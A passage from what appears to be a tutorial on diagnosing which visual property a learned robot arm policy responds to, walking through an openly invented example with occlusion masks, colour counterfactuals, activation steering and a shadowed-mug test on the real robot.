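Changing an object's attributes gives the most direct evidence that an existing policy uses a property, but someone has to list the property first, so a heatmap is a reasonable place to start. Methods that look inside the network can suggest properties that nobody had considered. For instance, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) link the features of a sparse autoencoder to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, then steer the features to see how each affects the action.

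### A diagnosis from start to finish

In this invented example, a robot arm that has learned to fetch red cubes from a white table picks up a dark blue mug. To exclude grasping, the engineer chooses the arm's speed toward the mug in the first half second, which is 8 cm/s, as the action target.

The first step is to find which object drives the action. Hiding the mug in every camera view cuts the arm's speed to 1 cm/s, while masks of the same size elsewhere leave it above 7.5 cm/s. The arm is therefore responding to the mug and not to something else, such as a drawer handle behind it.

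Next, the engineer re-renders the scene in a simulator with mugs of different colours.

| | Dark | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 8 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| Red | 8 cm/s | 2 cm/s |

Changing the brightness changes the speed by 6 cm/s, but changing the hue has no effect, and the interaction contrast is 8 − 2 − 8 + 2 = 0. Swapping the dark mug for a dark cube or ball barely changes the speed.

The engineer records the network's activations for matched dark and light mugs and averages the difference in each layer. Adding this average difference to the activations in one layer while the camera sees a light mug raises the speed from 2 to 7 cm/s, while a random change of the same size has no effect. The engineer then searches old recordings for other moments with high activity in that direction and finds white mugs in the shadow of a shelf. This suggests that the robot should go for a white mug if a shadow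 falls on it, which none of the earlier tests covered.

The last step is to test that prediction on the real robot. A shadow darkens the mug in the image without changing its paint, shape or weight. With a red cube and a white mug on the table, the robot takes the mug in 2 of 40 runs under even light (95% interval 1–17%) and in 31 of 40 when the mug is in shadow (62–88%). When a bare patch of table is shaded instead, the robot takes the mug in 3 of 40 runs, so the shadow alone does not attract the arm. If the robot had ignored the shaded mug, contrast with the white table would have become the better explanation, and the engineer would have repeated the colour test on a dark table.

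Chavan and colleagues studied a trained policy in a similar sequence, first testing it with look-alike objects, then examining its internal activations, then swapping the picture of the target. Their results show why activations need to be checked against behaviour. The policy with augmentation alone had a steadier internal state than the fully repaired policy when look-alikes appeared, but it correctly placed only 66% of the objects it lifted, while the fully repaired policy correctly placed every object it lifted.
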